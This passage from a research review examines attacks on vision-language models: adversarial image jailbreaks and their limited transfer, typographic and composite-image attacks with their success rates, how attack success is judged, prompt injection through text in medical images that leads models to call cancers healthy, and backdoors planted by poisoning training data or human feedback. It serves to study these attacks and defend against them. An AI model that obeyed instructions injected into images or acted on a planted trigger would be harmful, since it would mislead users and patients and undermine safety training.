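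The text attack did worse than the images in most categories, although it took about 12 times as much computation, and it reduced compliance with violent requests. Qi and colleagues did not conclude that text is inherently safer, since better search methods might close the gap.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared text and image attacks. Two text attacks on Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4, could each change up to 30 tokens and succeeded in 0% to 8% of cases. Image attacks succeeded in 100% of cases on every VLM tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. However, success only meant that a short toxic phrase chosen by the attacker appeared somewhere in the output. This included a case in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking.

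To find out whether the low scores for text meant that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were poor, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on an older model, GPT-2, using cases where brute-force search had already found a successful input. The better of the two attacks found one in only 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. They concluded that the attacks were poor and predicted that stronger ones would work on text-only models. Optimised strings did later work on models such as Llama-2 and Qwen. Text could therefore exploit the same weakness as images, but it took much more effort.

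### Toxic text and false descriptions in later tests

Researchers often use "jailbreak" and "successful attack" for quite different effects. In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) followed the design of the 2023 experiments, including the use of 66 derogatory sentences. They minimised a combination of the harmful-output loss and the average squared change to the pixels, instead of fixing a bound on the change. They tested BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, each with a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, and measured how often the models continued provocative text in a toxic way. The rate of toxic continuations, as rated by the automatic toxicity classifier Perspective API, rose from 33.7% to 69.2% for BLIP-2 and from 28.0% to 66.4% for MiniGPT-4.

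In June 2026, Florida International University, where the two researchers work, published Zimmerman's *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (2026). The article reported that the images "nearly doubled" the number of harmful responses and warned small businesses about the models they use. The size of the effect is right, but most of the increase is in toxic language, and a model that completes a rude sentence with more rude language hasn't necessarily complied with a request it would otherwise refuse. In an example closer to a jailbreak, an altered picture of a traffic light led BLIP-2 to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket.

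The improvement over plain PGD was also modest, since the best PGD image already reached 64.0% on BLIP-2. The altered image scored only 0.474 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical to the original, though Mia and Amini call their changes imperceptible. A PGD image with a bound of 16/255 scored 0.598.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) measured whether an altered image makes a model describe the wrong thing. They attacked only the vision encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four small open VLMs they tested. For each of 1,000 photos, they picked a second photo at random and altered the first so that the encoder's output resembled its output for the second. Another language model then judged whether the VLM's one-sentence description of the altered photo matched the second photo. In a separate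 test, they only tried to make the description stop matching the original photo.

| Model | Description matches the chosen photo, bound 0.05 → 0.20 | Description no longer matches the original, bound 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% → 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% → 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% → 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% → 1.6% | 93.0% |

These results suggest that it is easy to stop a small VLM from recognising a picture, but much harder to make it identify the picture as a specific other thing. The models differ widely, but this may not reflect how robust each one is. Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust, but the attack may have been poorly suited to its encoder, since they had to adapt the method to each model's encoder. The attack's success rate on Phi didn't rise when the permitted change became four times as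 large, although a working attack normally does better with a larger change. The 93% in the last column shows that Phi's encoder isn't stable in general.

Carlini and colleagues had also found differences between models. LLaVA needed the smallest pixel changes of the VLMs they attacked. They call it ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average changes they report differ by a factor of about three to five (0.86 for LLaVA and 2.5 to 3.9 for the rest). In all these cases the attacker had the weights of at least the vision encoder.

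### Which effects carry over to another model

When an attack transfers from the open model it was built on, called the surrogate, to the real target, the target may describe the picture wrongly or comply with a request it would otherwise have refused. In the first case, the photo assistant might report a red car as a blue van. In the second, it might read out the car's license plate. A wrong description is a failure of perception and doesn't necessarily mean the model broke a rule.

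Images altered to cause false descriptions transfer well, even to recent closed models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered images that OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models all misread through their ordinary websites. All three described a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't give a success rate. A 2025 paper on the same kind of attack, by Zhaoyi Li, Xiaohan Zhao and others, reports in its title over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper but treats this work as separate from jailbreaks, and a high success rate at causing false descriptions is only weak evidence that an attack can defeat refusal.

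The largest study of jailbreak images, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024), found almost no transfer between models. It covered more than 40 open VLMs with different vision encoders, language models and training data. The researchers optimised images so that a model, or a group of models, would give harmful and useful answers to many requests. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers for harmfulness and usefulness.

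Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised against but failed on every other model, including those with the same encoder or the same language model. Optimisation took about as long whether or not the target's language model had received safety training. One image optimised against eight VLMs at once jailbroke all eight, but none outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for the cases where transfer would be easiest. They took four VLMs that started from identical parts and differed only in how much extra data they had seen. An image optimized against one model scored about 87.5% on that model and 40% to 60% on the others, which had scored about 15% without it. An image optimized against a partly trained model lost most of its effect by the time that model had finished training. Images did not transfer at all between two otherwise identical models when one model's projector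 had first been trained alone. Transfer became strong only when they attacked eight close relatives of the target together, and an attacker targeting a closed product is unlikely to have such models.

These results seem to contradict those of Qi and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that such images did transfer between models. An image built on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, and one built on InstructBLIP raised it from 9.2% to 20.6% on LLaVA. But MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP contain the same frozen language model, and the figures come from the strongest of several images for each pair. The 2023 criterion for success was also easier to meet, since a toxic sentence was enough, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues required answers that would help someone do harm.

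### Why a jailbreak image is tied to one model

Text jailbreaks sometimes transfer between models, but image jailbreaks don't. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this is because text and images reach the language model differently. All models receive the same words, but an image arrives as vectors from a projector, and each VLM's projector has learned its own way of arranging them.

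They illustrate the argument with two models that give identical outputs for every input but store information internally in different directions, as if one were a rotated copy of the other. If the attacker changes the input, both models respond in the same way. Now suppose the attacker instead adds a change δ to the first model's internal vector, whose output depends on a set of weights *w*. The effect is *w* · δ in the first model and *w* · *Q*δ in the second, where *Q* is the rotation. For a random rotation of vectors with *H* numbers, the strongest such change keeps on average only this fraction of its effect, in absolute size:

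$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With *H* = 4,096, a common vector length in language models, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one.

Real models don't differ by random rotations, so the experiments matter more than the formula. Gupta and colleagues optimised text strings on two VLMs at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and were often higher when the language model came from the same family. They then skipped the encoder and projector and directly optimised the image vectors that enter the language model, and these attacks transferred. They also compared how different VLMs represent the same pictures, and found no two models with similar vectors just after the projector.

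Both findings suggest that the projector is the obstacle to transfer, which fits the failure between the two models whose projectors were trained differently. But the projector alone does not explain why images that cause false descriptions do transfer, since they pass through the same encoders and projectors. These images may change what the picture seems to show, which most encoders represent in some form because every VLM has to recognise objects such as dogs and pizzas. A jailbreak image may instead rely on incidental details of how one projector feeds one language model. The experiments with images did not test this explanation directly.

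Another explanation, which Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested, is that PGD has so many possible pixel values to choose from that it can find a solution that works for one model, or even for eight, without finding anything that models have in common. If so, restricting the image might help it transfer.

### Attacks that reach closed models

Cui and colleagues tested that idea. They optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B, requiring it to keep working when moved, rotated or resized. They also penalised fine-grained noise and rewarded answers with the right meaning rather than one exact wording. The resulting image has a visible pattern with letter-like shapes, somewhat like typographic images, which show a request as written text. They then tried the image on five other open VLMs. The average ASR rose from 6.0% to 52.2% on one set of requests and from 40.6% to 71.1% on another.

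The attack also adds words to the request that push the model towards complying, so Cui and colleagues repeated the test on four of those models without the image. The average ASR fell from 57.6% to 25.5% on the first set and from 71.8% to 40.8% on the second, so the image contributed about 30 points on both. On one model, a version of LLaVA, the words alone worked as well as the full attack. When they removed the restrictions on the image, it worked about as well as before on Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged over the two sets, but much less well on the other models, as the theory of too much freedom predicts.

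The results were weaker for commercial models, where the average attack success rate across GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 20.0% to 32.3%. All three are small, cheap models, and the test left out the most harmful requests. Some of the 12-point gain may come from the added words. Among open models, the attack transferred less well as the target grew larger, so larger commercial models may resist it better.

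Two papers from the second half of 2026 report success against stronger systems, but both give the attacker extra help. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps its pixel changes within 8/255 and optimises them with CLIP, a public vision-and-text encoder. It reports transfer to GPT-4o, Gemini and the Chinese model ERNIE, and its comparison with other attacks uses 40 requests. When a request has no picture of its own, the starting image is generated from the request, so it may already convey some of the harmful content before any pixel changes. Attributing a success to the pixel changes therefore requires knowing how often the same starting image works unaltered.

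*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that are 24.7 and 27.3 percentage points higher than those of FigStep, a well-known typographic attack. The method trains small classifiers on the target's responses to earlier jailbreak images to predict which new images it will refuse. The attacker needs only black-box access but must first send the target many images. A provider could notice these queries and block the account before the attack is ready, but would get no such warning of an image that transferred without them.

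The same study found that one successful image can be gradually changed into another without losing its effect. The researchers built two images that each defeated Qwen3-VL-8B, then tested 21 images along each of two paths between them. Only 12 worked on the straight path, which blends one image into the other, but all 21 worked on a curved path that the researchers had optimised. A filter that recognises one known adversarial image would therefore miss many others that the attacker could produce from it.

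*Mosaic* (2026), another attack on closed models, notes that researchers have mainly tested gradient-based attacks on targets similar to the surrogate. Dissimilar targets are harder to attack and have been tested less. For open models the danger is well established, since anyone can download the weights and run PGD on them. For the largest closed models, there is good evidence that a small pixel change can make them misread a picture. There is much less evidence that it can make them answer a request they would otherwise refuse, unless the attack also makes use of the accompanying text, the starting image or the target's own replies.

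## Images that show the harmful request as text or pictures

An attacker can put the harmful part of a request in an image, as printed text or a staged scene, and keep the typed question harmless. These attacks exploit a VLM's ability to read text in pictures and draw conclusions from scenes. They need only black-box access to the target, so the attacker doesn't have to compute gradients. Some take almost no effort. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) prepared images for 50 requests in under a minute.

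### Requests printed as text

FigStep is the best-known typographic attack. It puts the harmful request in an image as unfinished text, and the typed prompt only asks the model to complete it. Gong and colleagues tested it on six open VLMs with 500 questions. They tried each question five times and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced a prohibited answer. The average ASR was 44.8% with typed questions and 82.5% with images.

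The gain depended on how often the model originally refused. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama-2-Chat went from 23.8% to 82.6%, while one built on an early Vicuna model went only from 83.4% to 85.2% because it already answered most questions. The largest jump, from 8.2% to 87.0% on CogVLM, is misleading. CogVLM handled text without a picture badly and often replied that the image didn't mention the topic, so its low starting rate was due more to this problem than to refusals.

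To test whether the image mattered, Gong and colleagues typed the same words without it. LLaVA-1.5 complied with 60% of 50 requests, MiniGPT-4 with 30% and CogVLM with none. With the harmful part in the image, the rates were 92%, 90% and 82%. But an image of the original question, with a typed request to answer it, got only 0%, 26% and 4%. The attack therefore depends on both the image and the framing as a task to complete. The framing may work for the same reason as a forced opening, which is that a model filling in a document is less likely to begin with "Sorry".

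Gong and colleagues attribute the image's effect to safety training that covered text but not pictures of text. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when the questions were typed, but overlapped when they were shown as images. This fits the idea of mismatched generalisation, but the evidence is weak because in CogVLM the two groups overlapped even for typed questions, and the attack worked there too.

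Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measure the contribution of the image by sending the same attack text both ways and subtracting:

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{image}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{text}}$$

A negative Δ means the attack works better as typed text. They report that the attack's success is related to the distance between a text and its image in an embedding space. They tested three closed models with the provider's guardrails turned off, so their results describe the models and not the products people use.

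### Codes, composites and staged scenes

Later attacks disguise the printed request. One, called MML, mirrors, rotates or encodes the text in the image and tells the model how to recover it. Like the encoded requests used against GPT-4 in 2023, it exploits the model's ability to decode harmful requests in forms it hasn't learned to refuse.

Another attack draws the request as a flowchart. Others split it into parts. CS-DJ places the parts in a grid among unrelated, contrasting pictures, and its developers argue that the visual complexity distracts the model from safety. Gong and colleagues also built a version of FigStep that spreads fragments of the text over several images that are meaningless on their own. This version succeeded on 70% of 50 requests to GPT-4V, which OpenAI said it protected with a tool that reads text in images, compared with 34% for ordinary FigStep.

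Some attacks supply a context in which the request looks legitimate. VisCo invents a conversation around an image generated to match the request. In *Dressed in Authority*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put a real photograph and a softened version of the request on a page that looks like a journal article, a newspaper or an official form. They report high success rates on several strong models and argue that VLMs trust such pages because their training included so many authoritative documents. If so, the attack is the visual counterpart of a user telling the photo assistant they are a police officer.

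The evidence for this trust is only suggestive. In LLaVA, the first words of the answer drew heavily on logos, headers and column layouts, whatever the question was, but that doesn't show that these features made the model more willing to comply. GPT-4.1 rated the official-looking inputs as far less harmful than those of an older attack, but the older attack used openly harmful images. The method also rewords the request and replaces the typed question, so a high success rate doesn't show how much the official look contributes.

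### The same requests through four attacks

Each of these attacks changes several things about the image at once, so its success can't confirm its inventors' explanation of why it works. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, from October 2026, tries to separate the causes. Researchers at New York University sent 313 harmful requests to five models using four families of attack: FigStep, MML (in two versions), CS-DJ and VisCo.

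In a control experiment, GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the harmful requests when sent alone, 0.0% when sent with an unrelated photo, and 28.4% when sent as CS-DJ composites. The other four models complied with between 0.3% and 8.6% of the requests sent alone, and adding an unrelated photo changed those rates little. Each composite comes with its own harmless typed text, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole attack and doesn't show which feature of the image matters.

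| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| MML, mirrored text | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| MML, encoded text | 83% | 0% | 41% | 95% | 39% |
| CS-DJ | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| VisCo | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

These rates come from one attempt per request and are mostly accurate to within about five percentage points. No attack was the strongest on every model. GPT-4o resisted FigStep completely but complied with more than 80% of requests in mirrored or encoded text. Claude resisted both versions of MML, and only CS-DJ often succeeded against it. The results on GPT-4o therefore did not predict which attack would work best on Claude, and a developer who tested GPT-4o only with FigStep would have wrongly thought it safe.

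GPT-4o's results look like mismatched generalisation. OpenAI may have trained it to refuse plainly printed requests but not mirrored ones, though the experiment can't show this. Qwen3-VL-8B complied with mirrored text more than twice as often as with encoded text, perhaps because a small model often fails to decode encoded text. The researchers did not test how well each model could decode the images.

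A low ASR doesn't always mean that the model refused. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled most of a composite with random noise, and all 313 requests to Claude came back empty or with an error from Anthropic's service. The ASR was zero even though Claude never refused. When the composites contained scenes related to the request, the service intercepted 41.5% of them. The logs don't include the reason. The researchers didn't check whether interception also explains Claude's low ASRs for MML.

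None of the five models is at the current frontier. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025; the three open models have between 4 and 9 billion parameters. So the table is better evidence that models differ in vulnerability than it is of how often these attacks would succeed today.

### The one effect that the experiment isolated

The researchers attributed a change in success to a property of the image only if no other measured property differed. One comparison met this rule. It used composites in which some cells held the text of the request and the rest held scenes generated to match it. The researchers swapped the scenes so that each request appeared with scenes made for a different request. The image's level of detail, file size, number of cells and picture source stayed about the same.

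On Qwen3-VL-8B, the swap lowered the ASR by 11.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 16 points. Scenes related to the request therefore helped the attack on this model. On the other four models, the change ranged from a drop of 6 points to a rise of 4, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 6 to 10 points or more, so smaller ones may exist. In a repeat on Qwen3-VL-8B with 119 requests from another collection, the ASR fell by 6 points, which was too small a drop for a test of that size to confirm.

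The result for Qwen3-VL-8B may mean that related scenes make the model more willing to help, or that scenes of some other harmful activity make it more cautious. In the original test, 84% of the swapped scenes came from a different category of harm, such as violence instead of fraud. When the researchers swapped scenes only within a category, the ASR still fell by 9 points, so the change of category can't explain most of the drop. They did not test harmless unrelated scenes, which would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

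### Explanations that remain unproven

The CS-DJ paper attributes the attack's success to visual complexity, but a later test found evidence against the variety of pictures as a cause. The test kept the harmful text visible and varied the number of different pictures around it from one to nine. The ASR went from 46.0% to 45.4% on Gemma-3-4B and from 18.5% to 22.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B, and neither change was significant. The effect of the number of cells remains untested. In an early version of the experiment, the ASR on GPT-4o rose from 0.3% with a single cell to 30.7% with the full grid. However, the smaller grids left out the cells containing the harmful text, so those images never showed the request.

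Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking*, argue for a broader version of the idea, that dense text and images together overload the model's safety training. Their attack includes a long text jailbreak, so its success can't be attributed to the images alone.

They also looked for overload inside open models by comparing simple and complex versions of harmful requests. At a given layer, they blocked the flow of information from the image to the text and measured the effect on the first token of a refusal:

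$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p - p_{\text{blocked}}}{p}$$

*p* is the token's normal probability and $p_{\text{blocked}}$ is its probability with the flow blocked. If blocking lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.95 to 0.76, the index is 0.2, so a fifth of the probability depended on that flow. For complex requests, the index was higher and the models refused less often. Even when they did refuse, the first token was less certain. But the complex requests also had different wording and showed the harmful keyword in the image, which could cause the same changes without any overload. The corrected test on composites can't show whether overload is the cause either, because it varied only the pictures and not the amount of text.

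*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* found no evidence for another popular explanation, that the surrounding pictures draw the model's attention away from the harmful text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the cells with text took up a quarter of the grid but received 39% to 47% of the attention paid to the image, and that share differed little between more and less successful composites. In Gemma-3-4B, the text received about a quarter of the attention throughout.

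The density of visual information also remains unproven as a cause, because every comparison changed other properties too. For example, surrounding a FigStep image with blank cells raised the ASR on Gemma-3-4B from 29% to 46%, but it also shrank the text. Filling those cells with photographs raised the ASR to 64%, but it changed both the density and the source of the pictures. On GPT-4o, the ASR stayed at zero throughout.

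No single explanation seems likely to fit all the models. In CS-DJ composites, Gemma-3-4B complied most often when random noise surrounded the text (73%) and least often with sharp, unrelated photographs (41%). On Qwen3-VL-8B, noise gave a lower rate than either photographs or related scenes. The way photographs were fitted into the grid also had a larger effect than the factor the researchers isolated. On Gemma-3-4B, leaving white space around each picture and forcing it into a square gave ASRs of 60% and 41%, with photographs from the same collection. Two papers could therefore report quite different results for the same attack because their software draws the grid differently.

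### How a judge decides that an attack worked

An ASR also depends on the judge. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* the judge was a small language model, GPT-4o mini, applying a published scoring rubric called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With *r* = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, *s* for specificity and *c* for convincingness, the score is

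$$J = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as a success. Suppose the photo assistant reads out half a licence plate. If the judge rates the reply 3 for both qualities, the score is 0.5 and the attack succeeds, but lowering either rating to 2 would reduce the score to 0.375 and the attack would fail. The highest score among GPT-4o's replies to FigStep was 0.011, far below this threshold. Other models gave more replies close to it.

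To check the judge, a person labelled 250 replies, and the judge's labels matched the person's on 80% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.594, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was chosen to include many borderline replies, so agreement on a typical batch would probably be higher. But all the replies came from variants of FigStep, and one person's labels are an imperfect standard.

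Automated judges also differ from each other. The researchers rescored some of the results with another StrongREJECT judge, a model trained specifically for the task. For four variants of FigStep on Gemma-3-4B, the two judges' ASRs differed by about 2, 8, 18 and 10 points. Because the gap varies, changing the judge can change the measured effect of an image as well as the overall ASR. The isolated effect on Qwen3-VL-8B was a drop of about 12 points with the first judge and 21 with the second, so its direction is more certain than its size.

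People and automated judges can also differ by a wide margin. Gong and colleagues read 66,000 replies by hand because they did not trust the automated judges of the time. On a smaller set, people put FigStep's ASR on LLaVA-1.5 at 92%, while an automated judge put it at 72%. The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt has an independent 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

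$$1 - (1-0.12)^5 \approx 47\%$$

Repeated attempts at the same question aren't independent, since the attack fails on some questions every time. The attack success rate against MiniGPT-4 was about 60% after one attempt and 90% after five, whereas independent attempts would have given 99%.

These differences can make results look contradictory. Gong and colleagues report an ASR of 48% for FigStep on GPT-4o, but the ASR was 0% in the 2026 experiment. GPT-4o answered 28% of the earlier requests when they were typed, compared with 1.3% in the later experiment, so the earlier requests were milder. Some only asked for expert advice that usage policies restricted. The earlier tests also gave the attacker several attempts, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

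An attack can also fail because the model misses the harmful meaning of a picture. It may then give a harmless answer without refusing the request. MM-SafetyBench, a widely used test collection, pairs requests with generated pictures meant to convey the harmful intent. When Liu and colleagues redrew the pictures with a better generator and had GPT-4.1 check them, 70.2% were still ambiguous. ChatGPT and Gemini interpreted one picture, meant to show someone hacking into a database, as someone archiving documents.

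*DMN* (2026) tests a multi-image attack on ten models, including GPT-5. It uses GPT-4 as its judge, so its ASRs can't be compared directly with those of the October 2026 experiment. Comparisons between attacks within one paper are more reliable.

### Results on newer models

The overloading attack had an average ASR of 84.0% on GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, three closed models newer than GPT-4o. This was far above the best of the earlier attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried. However, all three models are lighter, cheaper versions of their makers' models, and stronger ones have since been released.

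In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 47,524 attack samples for testing those stronger models. They made the samples from 7,826 harmful requests using five published attacks, including MML, CS-DJ and flowcharts, and aimed them at six open VLMs. They then sent the samples to closed models from 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to see whether an attack prepared on one model also works on another.

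One of the five attacks also alters pixels, so the collection includes more than readable images. Most of the samples came from the open models whose attacks had transferred best in early tests, and a real attacker could select samples the same way.

Gallivanone and colleagues used a different judge, a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies. They chose it because recent models often give evasive or partly harmful answers instead of complying fully. Such answers are the hardest to classify, so the choice of judge may matter more for new models than for old ones.

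### Instructions in someone else's image

In the attacks so far, the user is the attacker, but a VLM also reads text in images that the user didn't make. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model will process for someone else. For example, someone might put up a street sign with instructions for the photo assistant to report that the street is empty, and a user who asked about a parked car would get a false answer. Unlike in FigStep, where the printed text and the typed question work together, the two conflict in a prompt injection, and the attack succeeds if the model follows the printed text.

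In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection with 18 medical images of confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe each image and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They ran 594 attacks in total, placing the instruction in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it.

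| Model | Cancers missed, no injection | Cancers missed, with injection | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The ASR here is roughly the increase in missed cancers, not the share of all attempts that ended in a miss. The figures combine results for instructions placed in the typed prompt, in the image itself and in the preceding image, so they don't measure attacks through images alone. The first two positions were harmful in almost all cases, though less so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions in the preceding image did less damage.

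The printed instruction doesn't have to be obvious to a doctor. Tiny or very faint text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was less effective on the Claude models, where the share of missed cancers fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 14% is below the 35% that Claude 3 Opus missed with no injection, which shows how uncertain figures from 18 images are.

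All the images contained a cancer, so the experiment didn't test whether an injection could also make a model report a disease that isn't there. The models date from 2024, and even without an attack they missed too many cancers for a hospital to rely on them. But the attack doesn't depend on poor medical knowledge. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without an injection and 89% when instructed to call the organ healthy.

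Refusal training offers little protection here, because a report that an organ looks healthy is not inherently harmful. A guard model that checks only the reply would receive an ordinary medical description. To detect the attack, a system has to distinguish instructions in the image from the doctor's instructions. Clusmann and colleagues tried adding instructions to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the answer, but the only significant improvement was in Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the ethical instructions.

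The attacker also doesn't need access to the hospital's model. Scans often come from outside practices on discs or through shared servers, and anyone who can alter a file along the way can add text to it. Clusmann and colleagues point out that a malicious browser extension could also add the text just before a doctor sends the image to the model's provider.

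## Backdoors planted through poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence what a model learns can pick an input in advance and teach the model how to respond to it, without having to search for one that defeats its refusals. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that this works on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding copies of training pictures that carry a small mark and a wrong label. In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits trained on such a mixture mislabelled more than 99% of marked digits as the attacker intended, while its error on ordinary digits stayed at about 0.5%. In a test with road signs, three classifiers, each trained with a different sticker, classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy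 on signs without stickers was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a classifier trained on clean data.

Gu and colleagues explain the result by imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and one that only detects the sticker and overrides the first when the sticker is present. The attacker usually can't add a second network, but training can produce weights that let a single network do both jobs. In one of the road-sign classifiers, three groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the sticker was present.

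### The training objective

If some of the fine-tuning examples come from an attacker, the loss has two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x, I, y) \in C} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, I) \;+\; \sum_{(x, I, y^{*}) \in P} -\log p_\theta(y^{*} \mid \tau(x, I))$$

θ is the model's weights. The first sum covers the clean examples *C*, each with a text *x*, an image *I* and the answer *y* that the developer wants. For the photo assistant, *C* includes ordinary questions paired with ordinary answers, and questions about licence plates paired with refusals. The second sum covers the poisoned examples *P*, where the function τ adds the trigger to the text or the image and *y*\* is the answer the attacker wants.

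An attacker who only contributes data needs no access to the training program, because the developer's software shuffles all the examples together. Each example adds one term to the loss, so this attacker can gain influence only by adding more examples or more effective ones. An attacker who runs the training can also give the poisoned examples extra weight or change other settings, as Gu and colleagues had to do in some of their digit experiments.

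A network with enough capacity can make both sums small by behaving differently when the trigger is present, so its performance on clean inputs can stay high.

### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the photo assistant on 20,000 clean examples and an attacker slips in 200 more, a poisoning rate of about 1% (200 out of 20,200). Each of the attacker's examples combines a street scene containing a certain pattern, a question about a licence plate, and a reply that reads out the number. Although the clean examples far outnumber the poisoned ones, none of them contains the pattern, so they don't show the model that it should refuse when the pattern is present.

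A toy model makes this concrete. Let *t* be 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if it isn't, and let the log-odds of reading out a plate be

$$s = a + b\,t$$

In the clean examples *t* is 0, so *b* has no effect on their loss and they determine only *a*. If training on them makes the assistant comply 5% of the time, *a* is about −2.9. Raising *b* always lowers the loss on the 200 poisoned examples, and nothing in the loss counteracts the increase. Once *b* reaches 5.9, the assistant complies 95% of the time when the pattern is present and still only 5% of the time when it is absent.

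Now suppose that the pattern is more common, and 50 of the clean examples happen to show it next to a plate question and a refusal. The model then has conflicting evidence about what to do, and the compliance rate that best fits the examples with the pattern is

$$\frac{200}{200 + 50} = 80\%$$

With 600 such refusals it would be 25%. Adding another 20,000 clean examples without the pattern wouldn't change either figure.

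Real networks have to learn to detect the trigger, because they have no weight reserved for it. They learn in a limited number of small steps, so a handful of poisoned examples usually isn't enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that models needed fewer poisoned examples when each training step was larger, as we would expect from this explanation.

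The clean examples also help the attacker. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden commands to their software tools, found that clean training data keeps the bad behaviour tied to the trigger. If the poisoned examples outnumber the clean ones, the model also misbehaves without the trigger, so a developer can catch the misbehaviour without knowing the trigger.

### How a backdoor against refusal differs

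The road-sign classifier had to learn one fixed wrong answer. A backdoor against refusal has no fixed answer to learn, because each harmful request calls for a different reply. The attacker wants a general change of policy, from refusing to complying, that also applies to requests that were not among the poisoned examples. For any harmful request with text *x* and image *I*, the goal is

$$p(\text{refusal} \mid x, I) \approx 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(\text{refusal} \mid \tau(x, I)) \approx 0$$

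The attack fails if the model learns to answer the poisoned requests but still refuses new ones, even when they contain the trigger. It also fails if the model learns to comply with every request, which can happen because training on harmful answers tends to weaken refusal in general. To prevent the second failure, the training data has to include similar requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. The developer's own safety examples may supply these.

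The attacker has an advantage because the model can usually already answer the requests it refuses. Refusal in many models depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply and on a signal in the activations, so a backdoor may only have to switch off that signal when the trigger appears. If so, teaching a model to comply with harmful requests in general whenever it sees the trigger would be easier than it sounds. Experiments on text models give mixed evidence on this.

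### Poisoning human feedback

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant such a backdoor through preference training. Their attacker is one of the people paid to compare answers for the reward model. This person writes harmful requests that end in a secret trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. If *t* is the trigger, the attacker wants a reward model *r* for which

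$$r(x, \text{safe}) > r(x, \text{harmful}) \qquad \text{but} \qquad r(x + t, \text{safe}) < r(x + t, \text{harmful})$$

The researchers simulated this attacker by editing a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. In a random subset, they added the trigger to the request and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

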